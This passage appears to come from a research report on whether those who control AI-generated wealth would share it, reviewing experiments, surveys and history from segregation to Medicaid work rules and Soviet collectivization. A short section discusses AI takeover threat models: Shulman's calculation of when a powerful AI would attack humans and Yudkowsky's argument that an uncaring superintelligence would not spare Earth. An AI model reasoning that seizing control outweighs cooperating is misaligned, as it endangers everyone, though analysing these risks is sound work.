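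*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) is the largest review of experiments in which people can destroy someone else's income. It combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people destroyed income in about 30% of the cases in which they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum. The rate ranged from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games built around feuds, so the average depends heavily on which games researchers ran.

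Across all the games, Karakostas and colleagues found no effect of having to pay to destroy money. In the games most like the two described above, a cost made people less likely to destroy any money but did not reduce the overall share destroyed. They could compare only free with costly destruction because pricing varied too much across studies. They also found that people destroyed money less often when the players had obtained it fairly.

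Published studies reported slightly less destruction than unpublished ones, which suggests that the findings don't result from journals preferring to publish nasty results. Experiments outside the laboratory found more destruction than those inside it. A substantial minority of people will therefore harm strangers for no profit, at least when the sums are small and the victim is anonymous. For them, as for the objecting controller in the model, making a benefit cheaper to provide removes only one of the reasons for withholding it.

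### Favouring one's own without harming others

None of this shows that hostility drives most discrimination. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that much of it comes from people favoring their own group while being indifferent to everyone else. A manager who hires only friends of friends may exclude every member of a minority without disliking any of them.

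*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combines 212 results from games in which people could help others at a cost to themselves. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation. They treated outsiders about as they treated strangers whose group they didn't know, which suggests that the gap came from favouring their own group. The gap was larger in games in which people's earnings depended on one another, so some of the favouritism probably came from expecting something back.

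In many of these games, the worst a player can do is give nothing, so a player who hates outsiders may make the same choice as one who doesn't care about them. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) avoided this problem by giving players two ways to help their own group. Both cost the same and helped the group equally, but one also took money from a rival group, while the other had no effect on it. Players overwhelmingly chose the option that didn't harm the rivals.

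People also seem to discriminate less when they are handing out something unpleasant. In *Categorization Is Not Enough* (1992), Mummendey and colleagues had people in arbitrary groups decide how long others had to listen to a nasty noise. The participants mostly divided the time evenly. Tajfel's boys were willing to give the other group less money, but they might not have been willing to hurt it.

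These findings support the assumption that a typical controller would be indifferent to outsiders rather than hostile. In the model, this kind of favouritism does less harm as wealth grows. The main evidence against this assumption comes from money-burning games, where Karakostas and colleagues found somewhat more destruction against outsiders, though they did not find this in the full set of studies.

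Groups assigned arbitrarily in a laboratory also have no history with each other. Brewer thought loyalty to one's own group could turn into hatred when people see another group as a threat or believe themselves morally superior to it, and when leaders exploit these feelings to gain power. The Khmer Rouge's treatment of the Cham went beyond favoring their own group. The experiments suggest how most people treat other groups when nobody has taught them to hate a particular one, but some rulers will have been taught to do so.

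### How many people would create a hell

People can also hate others for their conduct instead of their group. Most people think wrongdoers deserve some punishment even when it does no further good, but they usually have in mind a limited sentence for a few serious criminals. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens one of his books with a fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he firmly rejects acting on it. To find out how many people would go further, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the UK, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

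They asked respondents how far they agreed with the statement that, if hell didn't exist, humans should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also asked whether the world should have a system that inflicts unbearable pain on deserving people forever, and whether respondents would create one if they could. Because agreement alone might mean little, the researchers also asked how long the most evil people should suffer and what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. They counted someone as a consistent supporter of creating hell only if the person agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" for the duration and gave a share of at least 1%.

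| Country group | Create a hell | World should have such a system | Would create the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and Pakistan | 11–14% | 8–11% | 7–11% |
| China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | 19–25% | 19–24% | 16–23% |

These percentages cover only the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. The researchers also excluded anyone whose answers were badly inconsistent, such as someone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever, which adds up to well over 100%.

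Excluding nearly two-thirds of a sample is a bad sign. The Pakistani sample was the worst, since only 13% of participants met the standards. Even among those who did, 51% agreed with creating hell, but 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Some people may support the threat of hell as a deterrent without wanting anybody to stay there. Stricter and looser exclusion rules gave similar results.

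Random clicking can't easily explain all the consistent support for creating hell. The duration question had 11 options, so someone clicking at random would count as a consistent supporter only about 4% of the time. But someone hurrying through the survey might read every question as asking whether evil people are bad, and give the harshest answer each time. Althaus and his co-authors raise this possibility, and also warn that translations may have changed the meaning of questions and that people who take online surveys aren't typical of their countries. In one American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another.

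The more important doubt is whether people would act on these answers. Very few will ever decide whether to build a hell, and most might recoil if they had to. The researchers reply that a controller with very capable AI could carry out such a wish almost as easily as answering a survey. The controller would only have to state the wish and would never have to see the result. This makes the answers more worrying, although someone who knows an order will be obeyed is likely to think about it longer than someone paid per survey.

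Support for creating hell correlated modestly (0.25 to 0.37) with sadism and with several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that some sources of knowledge should never be doubted. So supporters were somewhat more sadistic and dogmatic than average, but many probably weren't especially sadistic.

Herd's estimate that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic toward most others is compatible with this survey, because the respondents had evil people in mind, not most people. Even so, more than half of them thought at least 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or more. Someone who wants a person to suffer forever is unlikely to offer them free health care. Withholding a benefit is a much milder punishment than hell, so more people might support it, although the survey didn't cover this.

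### Closing schools and pools to avoid sharing them

In the American South, white officials sometimes closed public services that their own voters used rather than share them with Black residents. These closures are unusually good evidence that the officials objected to sharing them, because the services already existed and the officials' own voters lost them too.

Black pupils in Prince Edward County, Virginia, went on strike in 1951 over conditions at their high school, which was so overcrowded that some classes met in tar-paper shacks. Their lawsuit became part of *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional. In 1959, facing an order to desegregate, the county's supervisors refused to levy any school taxes, and the public schools closed for five years.

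White residents set up a private foundation to teach white children, which soon relied on state and county tuition grants. About 1,700 Black children lost their schools. Some families sent children to live with relatives elsewhere, but many others had no formal schooling until a temporary free school opened in 1963. Some poor white children missed school too. In *Griffin v. County School Board* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the county had denied Black children equal protection of the law, and the public schools reopened that autumn.

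The supervisors saved money at first, but thrift doesn't explain their decision, since they had paid for segregated schools for decades and later helped to pay for private ones. White leaders also offered to help set up a separate private school for Black children, which Black residents turned down because they wanted to continue the legal fight. The offer may have been partly tactical, since a private school for each race would have made the closure easier to defend. Still, it suggests that the leaders objected mainly to integration and were willing to let Black children go uneducated to prevent it.

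Jackson, Mississippi, had five public swimming pools in the early 1960s, four for white residents and one for Black residents. After a court ruled against segregation in public facilities in 1962, the city desegregated its parks, zoo and golf courses. It closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, a white pool owned by the YMCA. The YMCA kept running that pool, apparently for white swimmers only. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the closures 5–4, partly because the city had closed the pools to both races.

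The city may really have feared violence, but that violence would have come largely from white people who objected to sharing the pools. Keeping the pools open would have cost the city little, and white residents gave up three pools to avoid integrating them. Wealthier families could swim at private clubs, so many supporters of the closure probably lost less than people who couldn't afford to join one.

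Jackson had been willing to provide a pool for Black residents as long as they swam separately from white residents. A controller with the same objection to mixing might hand out money and medicine freely, because recipients can use them separately, but refuse to share schools, neighbourhoods or political power. Segregation had also made the separate services worse for Black people, so a controller who accepts sharing on condition of separation may still give the other group less.

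### Race and support for welfare

Most voters never face a choice as extreme as the closures, but they do vote on how much to spend on the poor. In *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004), the economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser attribute about half of the gap between American and European welfare spending to America's greater racial diversity, and the rest largely to political institutions. They argue that people are less willing to support the poor when many of the poor belong to another race, and that politicians who oppose redistribution take advantage of this. American states with larger Black populations also tended to pay lower benefits.

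The political scientist Martin Gilens found in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999) that most Americans wanted the government to help the poor but disliked "welfare", which many white people associated with Black recipients. White people who thought Black people were lazy were much more likely to oppose it. Gilens partly blamed the news media, which used pictures of Black people in stories about poverty far out of proportion to their share of the poor. On his account, opponents thought they were refusing to reward idleness, which is a punitive motive, but whom they considered idle depended on racial prejudice.

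Loyalty to one's own group also seems to matter. Erzo Luttmer (2001), in *Group Loyalty and the Taste for Redistribution*, found that Americans supported welfare more when a larger share of the recipients living near them were of their own race. Brewer's view would predict this pattern, which can occur without hostility to other groups.

Comparisons between places can mislead because diverse places differ from others in many ways, so later researchers looked for better tests. Dahlberg, Edmark and Lundqvist (2012) studied a Swedish programme that placed refugees in towns across the country, and concluded that residents of towns that took in more refugees became less supportive of redistribution. Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom (2017) reanalysed the data and found that this result depended on questionable choices about the sample and the measurements, which leaves the Swedish evidence inconclusive.

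Survey experiments give clearer results. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) questioned about 22,500 people in six rich countries and found that asking them about immigrants before asking about redistribution made them less supportive of redistribution. In *Privilege on the Precipice*, Wetts and Willer (2018) showed some white Americans evidence that their group was losing its economic advantage. These people became less supportive of welfare programmes described as mainly helping minorities, but not of programmes described as mainly helping white people. This resembles the behaviour of Tajfel's boys, who also cared about keeping their group ahead of the other.

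None of these studies can separate dislike from weak goodwill, because welfare costs taxpayers money. A voter who wishes Black recipients only slightly well may oppose a programme that costs $500 a year but accept it at $5, while one who thinks the recipients deserve to be poor may oppose it at any price. Jackson's voters faced a choice closer to the $5 one, and their city still closed its pools.

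## Conditions meant to improve how recipients live

Most of the Americans Gilens studied wanted to help the poor without rewarding idleness, and a work requirement is meant to do both. Its supporters usually add that working is good for recipients, and many of them sincerely believe this.

### Mead's argument for help with conditions

The political scientist Lawrence Mead made the best-known case for such conditions in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and *The New Paternalism* (1997). He thinks most long-term welfare recipients want to hold jobs and finish school, as other people do, but often fail to act on those wishes. In his view, money alone doesn't fix this, but a programme might if it requires people to show up somewhere every morning and sends a caseworker to find them when they don't. Mead calls this "help and hassle", and he hopes the routine becomes a habit.

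People with good salaries also misjudge their own interests, and many would save nothing for old age if the law did not require them to save. Conditions are even easier to justify when one person decides and another bears the consequences, as when parents take a daughter out of school because they need her wages.

Mead also argues that voters resent unconditional aid and will pay for more aid if recipients have to make an effort. If he is right, insisting on unconditional aid could leave the poor with less. Similarly, the paternalist in the model gives aid with conditions but would refuse to give it without them.

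Some evidence supports him. *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* (2001), by Hamilton and colleagues, reports on 11 mandatory American programmes, each tested by randomly assigning welfare recipients to the programme or to a control group. Nearly all the programmes raised employment and earnings over five years. But the gains had mostly faded by the end, which suggests that people had not formed lasting habits. Total incomes hardly changed, because people lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages.

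Mead's argument also has problems even if we accept its premises. If people miss appointments because their lives are in disarray, stopping their payments for it will mostly hurt those in the worst disarray. Officials know much less about a recipient's circumstances than she does, and may think she is lazy when she is nursing her father. A controller of AI wealth would have no taxpayers to win over and little use for anybody's labour, so a work requirement would mean inventing jobs, though a controller who thinks work builds character might want it anyway.

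### Why people restrict strangers' choices

To find out what makes people paternalistic, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne some control over what strangers could choose. In one round, the options were €15 in six months, €3 that day plus €10 in six months, or €5 that day plus €1 later. The participants, called Choice Architects, decided which options to leave available. They gained nothing by removing an option, and could instead write the stranger a message or mark an option as a bad idea.

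They removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. About 38% never removed an option in the main rounds. Those who removed options generally thought they were helping, and the researchers found no sign that they did it simply because they enjoyed being in control.

Economists often defend this kind of interference on the grounds that immediate rewards are tempting. If that were the participants' reason, delaying every payment by a week should have made them less strict, but they became slightly stricter. They seem to have disapproved of impatience regardless of its cause.

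The participants also tended to impose their own ideals. Patient participants demanded more patience from others than those who struggled with temptation did. Similarly, light drinkers were keener than heavy drinkers on raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. Patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones but did not expect those limits to get in the way more often, because people wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they would themselves. A ruler who does not drink could make the same mistake and ban alcohol in the sincere belief that few people would mind.

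When the participants could raise a different stranger's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86% did so, which is roughly what Herd, given his optimism, would predict. But those who gave the €1 removed the least patient option just as often as the whole group did, so their kindness did not extend to letting others choose.

The stakes were a few euros. Participants were much more lenient toward strangers who described themselves as impatient and happy that way than toward those who were unhappy about being impatient. So recipients may be able to make a paternalist more lenient by explaining themselves, if the paternalist has any reason to listen.

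### Cash with and without conditions in Malawi

Sincere paternalists could still be right about what is good for people. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reports an unusually direct test of this in Zomba, a poor district of Malawi. The researchers followed 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were unmarried and in school when the study began. They randomly divided the district's neighbourhoods into three groups. In 46 neighbourhoods, families received monthly payments only if the girl attended at least 80% of school days. In 27, families received the same payments whether or not she attended, and in 88 they received nothing. Parents got $4 to $10 a month and the girl got $1 to $5, for two years.

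Requiring attendance kept more girls in school, with unconditional cash reducing dropout by only 43% as much as conditional cash did. Girls with the condition also did better in English than those without it. The researchers nearly missed the difference in dropout because unconditional cash looked better in the girls' own reports. Teachers' answers and attendance registers showed that many girls without the condition had claimed to be enrolled when they weren't.

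The results were reversed for marriage and pregnancy. By early 2010, 18% of the girls who received nothing had married. Unconditional cash reduced the share who had married by 44% and the share who had ever been pregnant by 27%. Conditional cash had no clear effect on either.

The explanation is that girls who left school lost their payments under the condition. About half of these girls were married by the end, the same share as among dropouts who had never been offered money. Dropouts who kept receiving cash were about half as likely to be married. Baird and colleagues roughly estimate that 61% of girls would have stayed in school with unconditional money, another 8% would have stayed only because of the condition, and 31% would have left either way. By these estimates, the condition cut off payments to nearly four girls for each one it kept in school.

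Whether the condition was worthwhile depends on what the money was for. If it was for schooling, the condition also made that goal cheaper to achieve. The smallest conditional payment, a total of $5 a month, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did, and checking attendance cost little. A controller with plenty of money has less reason to care about the savings, and could pay for the girls' schooling and keep supporting those who left school.

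The condition also did little to build habits. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019), in *When the Money Runs Out*, interviewed the young women again more than two years after the payments ended. Among those who had been in school at the start, nearly all the differences between conditional and unconditional cash had disappeared. The benefits of unconditional cash had mostly disappeared too, and marriages and births had risen sharply soon after the money stopped. However, children born to recipients of unconditional cash during the programme were taller for their age. Conditional cash had lasting effects on schooling and childbearing only among a separate group of girls who had already dropped out when the study began. It brought many of them back to school but didn't raise their later earnings. Everyone offered money in that group faced the condition, so the study can't show whether unconditional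 cash would have done the same.

Governments may be able to get much of the benefit of conditional payments without threatening to withhold them. Benhassine and colleagues (2015), in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, tested payments in Morocco that officials described as help with education but didn't tie to attendance. These payments raised attendance about as much as payments that were tied to it. This should appeal to paternalists who care more about schooling than obedience.

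### Work requirements for Medicaid

The United States is about to apply a work condition to far more people through Medicaid, its public health insurance for people on low incomes. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to take coverage away from adults who didn't report 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, starting with those aged 30 to 49. At first they could report only online. Within months, more than 18,000 people, about a quarter of those the rule covered, lost their insurance. A federal judge blocked the rule in March 2019.

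*Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019) surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states and found no rise in employment. More than 95% of the people covered by the rule already met the work requirement or should have been exempt, so it could improve the behaviour of at most one person in twenty. Many others lost their insurance because they hadn't heard of the rule or couldn't use the website.

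After refusing for a decade to extend Medicaid to all poor adults, Georgia began offering it in 2023 to those who could show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities. ProPublica and The Current reported that about 6,500 people had enrolled after 18 months, roughly 75% fewer than the state had forecast. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported that by early 2025 the programme had cost $54.2 million to administer and had paid for $26.1 million of care.

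Georgia appears to have spent two dollars on administration for each dollar of medical care, although some of that money went on computer systems that the state needed to build only once, and the federal government covered nearly 90% of the administrative bill. The federal government would also have paid 90% of the cost of covering everyone, but the state's 10% share for several hundred thousand people would still have been much more than it spent on the conditional programme. A wish to save money may therefore explain Georgia's choice as well as principle does. The few thousand people who enrolled were better off than they would have been without insurance.

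A 2025 law extends the requirement to 44 states, counting Washington, D.C., according to KFF's *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). From 1 January 2027, these states must check whether adults aged 19 to 64 in the relevant groups work, study or volunteer enough, or qualify for an exemption. States were struggling to get ready, and on 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, let them wait until the end of June 2027 to refuse or remove people. They have until 11 December 2026 to decide whether to use the extra time.

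Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules early, in May 2026. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that people there have been losing coverage mainly because of paperwork. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, describes an Omaha man who learned he had kidney cancer and shortly afterward was told by his hospital that he was no longer insured.

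Unlike Georgia's programme, the national requirement will almost certainly save the government money. According to the Washington Times (2026), states are getting $200 million in federal grants for their new systems, plus $600 million of free and discounted services from technology companies. The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to cut federal spending by about $326 billion over ten years. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) notes that it also expected 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034. CMS forecasts that a little over 3 million people a year will lose Medicaid once the rule is fully in force, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, estimates that 4.9 to 10.1 million could lose it in 2028.

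Nearly all of the saving comes from people losing coverage. If everybody complied, the government would pay for the compliance checks and for almost as much medical care as before, saving money only on people who found jobs good enough to take them off Medicaid. The requirement would therefore save little if it succeeded in getting people to work. Legislators who count on the $326 billion are expecting millions of people to lose coverage, even if they defend the requirement by appealing to the dignity of work. Congress passed it in the same law as large tax cuts, which suggests that the money mattered a great deal.

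### Moral conditions on foreign aid

It can be harder to explain conditions on foreign aid as a way to save money. Since 1973 American law has barred the use of US foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. In 1984 the Reagan administration introduced the Mexico City policy, which required foreign organisations that wanted American family-planning money to promise not to perform or promote abortion, even with funds from elsewhere. Democratic presidents have since dropped the policy and Republican ones have restored it. Donald Trump extended it to nearly all global health aid in 2017 and restored it in January 2025. A year later his administration announced that it would apply to most other non-military aid too.

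The policy saves little, because the government can give the same money to organisations that agree to the terms. It may also increase abortions. Brooks, Bendavid and Miller (2019), in *USA aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa*, compared countries that relied heavily on American family-planning aid with countries that relied on it less. While the policy was in force under George W. Bush, abortions in the heavily reliant countries rose by about 40% relative to the others, and use of modern contraception fell by about 14%. Both changes reversed when Barack Obama lifted the policy. This is probably because some organisations that refused the condition had been major suppliers of contraceptives and had to close clinics when they lost the money.

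Women often don't tell interviewers about abortions, so the 40% figure is uncertain. But underreporting could explain the whole pattern only if women's willingness to report them had changed with American elections, and mostly in the countries that relied on American aid.

A government that wanted fewer abortions would have good reason to reconsider the condition. Many supporters doubt the research, and others want instead to have no part in abortion or in funding people who perform it. For them this is a sacred value of the kind Tetlock studied, and evidence about the number of abortions doesn't affect it.

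The contraceptives that the United States left in Belgium in 2025 are a purer case of withholding a benefit. After the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, about $9.7 million worth of implants, injections, pills and intrauterine devices remained in storage there, most of it meant for Africa. In July the State Department confirmed that it planned to burn them, at a cost of about $167,000. Officials had turned down offers from the UN's population fund, which would have bought the stock; MSI Reproductive Choices, a charity that would have paid for repackaging and shipping; and the International Planned Parenthood Federation, which would have taken it at no cost to the American government.

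The department called the products "abortifacient", and officials pointed to rules against helping organisations involved in abortion. None of the products ends an established pregnancy. Some opponents of abortion object to anything that might stop a fertilised egg from implanting, so an official could sincerely apply the word to an IUD. It fits implants and injections badly, since they work mainly by preventing ovulation. The rules explain why the department didn't want to give the stock to certain organisations better than they explain why it wouldn't sell to a UN agency or why it didn't look harder for a buyer it approved of.

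Ending the aid programme was only a refusal to help, but paying to destroy goods that others wanted to buy is much closer to forbidding them. Disorganisation may have contributed, since USAID had lost nearly all the staff who would have arranged a transfer, but the charities had offered to do that work. The department also stressed that it wasn't destroying condoms or HIV drugs. That suggests a moral objection to particular products, and perhaps to the people offering to distribute them.

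The stock was not burned on schedule because Flanders, the Belgian region where it was stored, restricts the incineration of usable goods. In September American officials told the *New York Times* that they had destroyed it, but Flemish inspectors then found it still in storage. By late 2025, Flemish officials said most of it had been kept in a warehouse unfit for medicines and was no longer usable. The International Planned Parenthood Federation had estimated that the supplies would have served 1.4 million women and girls.

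### When checking becomes almost free

Georgia's administrative costs and the cost of checking attendance in Malawi depended mostly on how much human work was involved. Computers can eliminate most of that work, as Australia found with a system that became known as Robodebt. Robodebt enforced an income rule rather than a rule about behavior, but much the same records can be used to check whether somebody worked enough hours.

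Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks. Officials had long compared these reports with yearly figures from the tax office and looked into about 20,000 of the worst mismatches a year by hand. From 2016 a computer did the comparison and sent letters, and soon it was handling about 20,000 mismatches a week.

The government's computer spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits from January to June. The computer assigned her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, which made it look as if she had been hiding income since January. The government then told her to repay some of her benefits unless she could prove otherwise. This saved the government the work of investigating but left that work to recipients, many of whom no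 longer had payslips from years before.

The government conceded in 2019 that it had no legal basis for raising debts this way, and later refunded A$751 million to about 381,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By the commission's figures, the scheme cost roughly A$970 million to run and unwind, and saved about A$406 million. Although each check cost very little, the scheme lost money because the checks were wrong so often.

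Better systems will make fewer mistakes. CMS is already urging states to confirm people's work from data they hold before asking for documents, which should spare many working people the trouble that Nebraskans have had. But accurate monitoring also makes it practical to enforce rules that nobody would have paid inspectors to police, such as rules about drinking, churchgoing or raising children. People have often escaped bad rules because officials couldn't watch everyone, as the secret schools in Afghanistan did for a while. Accuracy also doesn't help people who have broken the condition. A perfect attendance system in Malawi would still have stopped the payments to every girl who left school.

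## Doctrines that treat present consumption as waste

Officials who put conditions on welfare usually want at least some people to qualify. But a controller can wish everyone well and still give them nothing, because the resources would do more for a cause it values more. If that cause can always use more resources, feeding people takes resources from it no matter how rich the controller becomes.

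### Wants that money can satisfy

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that whether a powerful AI system would fight humans for control depends on how much it expects to gain by cooperating, compared with what it expects from attacking and perhaps failing. He suggests, among other things, building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources.

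Suppose a system has a 10% chance of seizing all the world's resources and gets nothing if it fails. People offer it a millionth of those resources to cooperate. If its wants are satiable enough that a millionth gives it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, it should take the offer. If it values every unit of resources equally, the gamble is worth 100,000 times as much to it as the offer.

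Among human controllers, moral aims are more often insatiable than selfish ones. One person can eat only so many dinners, but the number of people who could be happy has no obvious limit. On many moral views, a happy life is worth just as much if trillions of others are happy too. A selfless controller who holds such a view might therefore share less than a selfish one.

This is only a tendency. A limited amount of food will satisfy the moral aim of ending hunger, and selfish people may find new things to want. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that people might collect galaxies the way they collect stamps. It also points out that billionaires give barely a larger share of their wealth to charity than the middle class does, which counts against the idea that selfish wants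 run out.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known argument that unused resources are a moral loss. Bostrom observes that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so every year's delay in settling space wastes some of it.

To estimate the loss, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumes it has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Each star could power computers performing 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. Together, the stars could therefore support about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated lives at a time. A century's delay loses about that many potential lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. If only biological humans count, and each star supports 10 billion of them,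 the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to favor the fastest possible growth. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could speed up or delay settlement by decades at most, so losing the future altogether would be far worse than reaching it late. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a loss by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

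Bostrom's conclusion also gives such a utilitarian a reason to look after people alive today. Suppose that feeding and housing everyone took 1% of the world's resources for a century, and that this delayed the settlement of space by a year. By Bostrom's exchange rate, the delay would be worth accepting if feeding and housing everyone reduced existential risk by one in a billion. It very probably would reduce the risk by that much, because hungry people riot and start wars.

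This reason is only as strong as the danger. A controller who already had secure power and had dealt with the main risks would gain no safety by feeding people. Those people's happiness would still count, but no more than that of any new people the controller could create with the same resources.

Bostrom also considers utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, because it would cut about 40 years from each life. But they have much more at stake if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the wealth of space. They should then want fast progress as well as safety, since people who die of old age before then would get none of that wealth. A controller with this view would have little reason to treat what living people consume as waste.

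### A two-billionth of the Sun

Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have argued that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because there are so many resources elsewhere in the solar system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that such AI could kill everyone, replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). To keep Earth sunlit, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a hole, giving up one two-billionth of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give it to a stranger for no reason. If the AI doesn't care about people, it is slightly better off closing the hole.

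Trade wouldn't necessarily help. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that the weaker country survives and keeps its land. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses. When cars arrived, many owners sent their horses to the glue factory because a horse's work was no longer worth its hay. People on Earth would similarly have to produce something worth more to the AI than the sunlight they used.

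The example seems to support Herd as well as Yudkowsky, since an AI or a human ruler with even slight concern for people would give up almost nothing by sparing them. But how that concern works matters a great deal for a maximizer.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a happy digital mind needed the same, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about a million of them for every person now alive. A controller who wanted as many happy minds as possible would therefore take that sunlight, even if they valued each human as much as a thousand digital minds. This is the linear case of the model, in which giving up the sunlight is just as great a loss however many other stars the controller owns. If the controller instead set aside a billionth of everything for humans, leaving Earth its sunlight would use less than half of that share.

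*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes many ways digital minds could get more out of resources than humans do. They might think thousands of times faster, feel more intense pleasure, or want things that are very easy to provide. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce. Such minds could also copy themselves quickly, so their claims on public money might be "effectively insatiable".

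Shulman and Bostrom think this should worry non-utilitarians too, because anyone who believes public money should go where it helps most could end up with little reason to spend it on humans. They think ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They would like people to decide in advance which kinds of minds to create.

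### Soviet collectivization

Some rulers have chosen between food and factories, though none has yet had to choose between people and digital minds. In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Yevgeni Preobrazhensky argued that a socialist state had to build industry largely at the expense of peasants, who were most of the population. He wanted to do this mainly by paying them little for grain and charging them a lot for manufactured goods. Stalin told party leaders in 1928 that peasants were paying a kind of "tribute" to industry. From the winter of 1929–30 he forced them into collective farms, where officials could take the grain directly.

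The economist Abram Bergson estimated that investment rose from about an eighth of Soviet output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937. The state collected about 11 million tonnes of grain from the 1928 harvest and nearly 23 million from the much poorer harvest of 1931. It exported around 5 million tonnes a year in 1930 and 1931, largely to pay for foreign machinery. Davies and Wheatcroft estimate in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine that followed.

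The government cut grain exports to about 1.7 million tonnes in 1932 and exported a similar amount in 1933. At half a kilogram a day, 1.7 million tonnes would have fed more than 9 million people for a year. So the leaders could have prevented a large share of the deaths by giving up some imports.

Stalin also had a military reason for haste. In February 1931 he told factory managers, "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries", and said the country had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years later. A ruler with the same fear of invasion but no interest in socialism might also have squeezed the peasants, though he would have needed healthy soldiers and working farms.

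Collectivization badly damaged the farms. Many peasants killed their animals to avoid handing them over, and the number of horses fell by about half between 1929 and 1933. Factories then had to supply tractors to replace the horses. The economist Michael Ellman concluded in 1975 that, after accounting for what industry supplied to farms, farming had not provided the extra resources for investment under the first five-year plan.

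Scholars dispute how much the Soviet Union gained from this. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that Soviet industry grew impressively and that people were consuming about a quarter more by the late 1930s than in 1928. But he credits investment in heavy industry and generous funding for factories, and thinks collectivization added little. Ellman and other critics find his account of living standards too favourable.

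Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing Stalin's economy with a continuation of pre-revolutionary trends. In their model, his policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16% after that. Someone born in 1928 was about 1% worse off over a lifetime, even without counting the harm from political repression.

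Both sides of this debate imply that a ruler who only wanted industry had good reason to leave the peasants enough to eat. The doctrine explains why Stalin invested so much and accepted hunger as a result, but not some of his harshest measures. In January 1933 he barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region to look for food. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33*, found that death rates were higher where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, including outside Ukraine, and that differences in how much food each region produced didn't account for this. Davies and Wheatcroft think Stalin neither expected nor wanted the famine. He may not have wanted it at first, but hostility to peasants, and to Ukrainians in particular, seems to have affected whom he let die.

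### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong announced in November 1957 that China would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. The next year his government merged collective farms into huge communes and put tens of millions of villagers to work making steel, often in backyard furnaces, while crops rotted in the fields. China later published official statistics for these years:

| Year | Investment, % of national income | Grain harvest, million tonnes | Grain taken by the state, million tonnes | Grain exports, million tonnes | Deaths per 1,000 people |
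|---|---|---|---|---|---|
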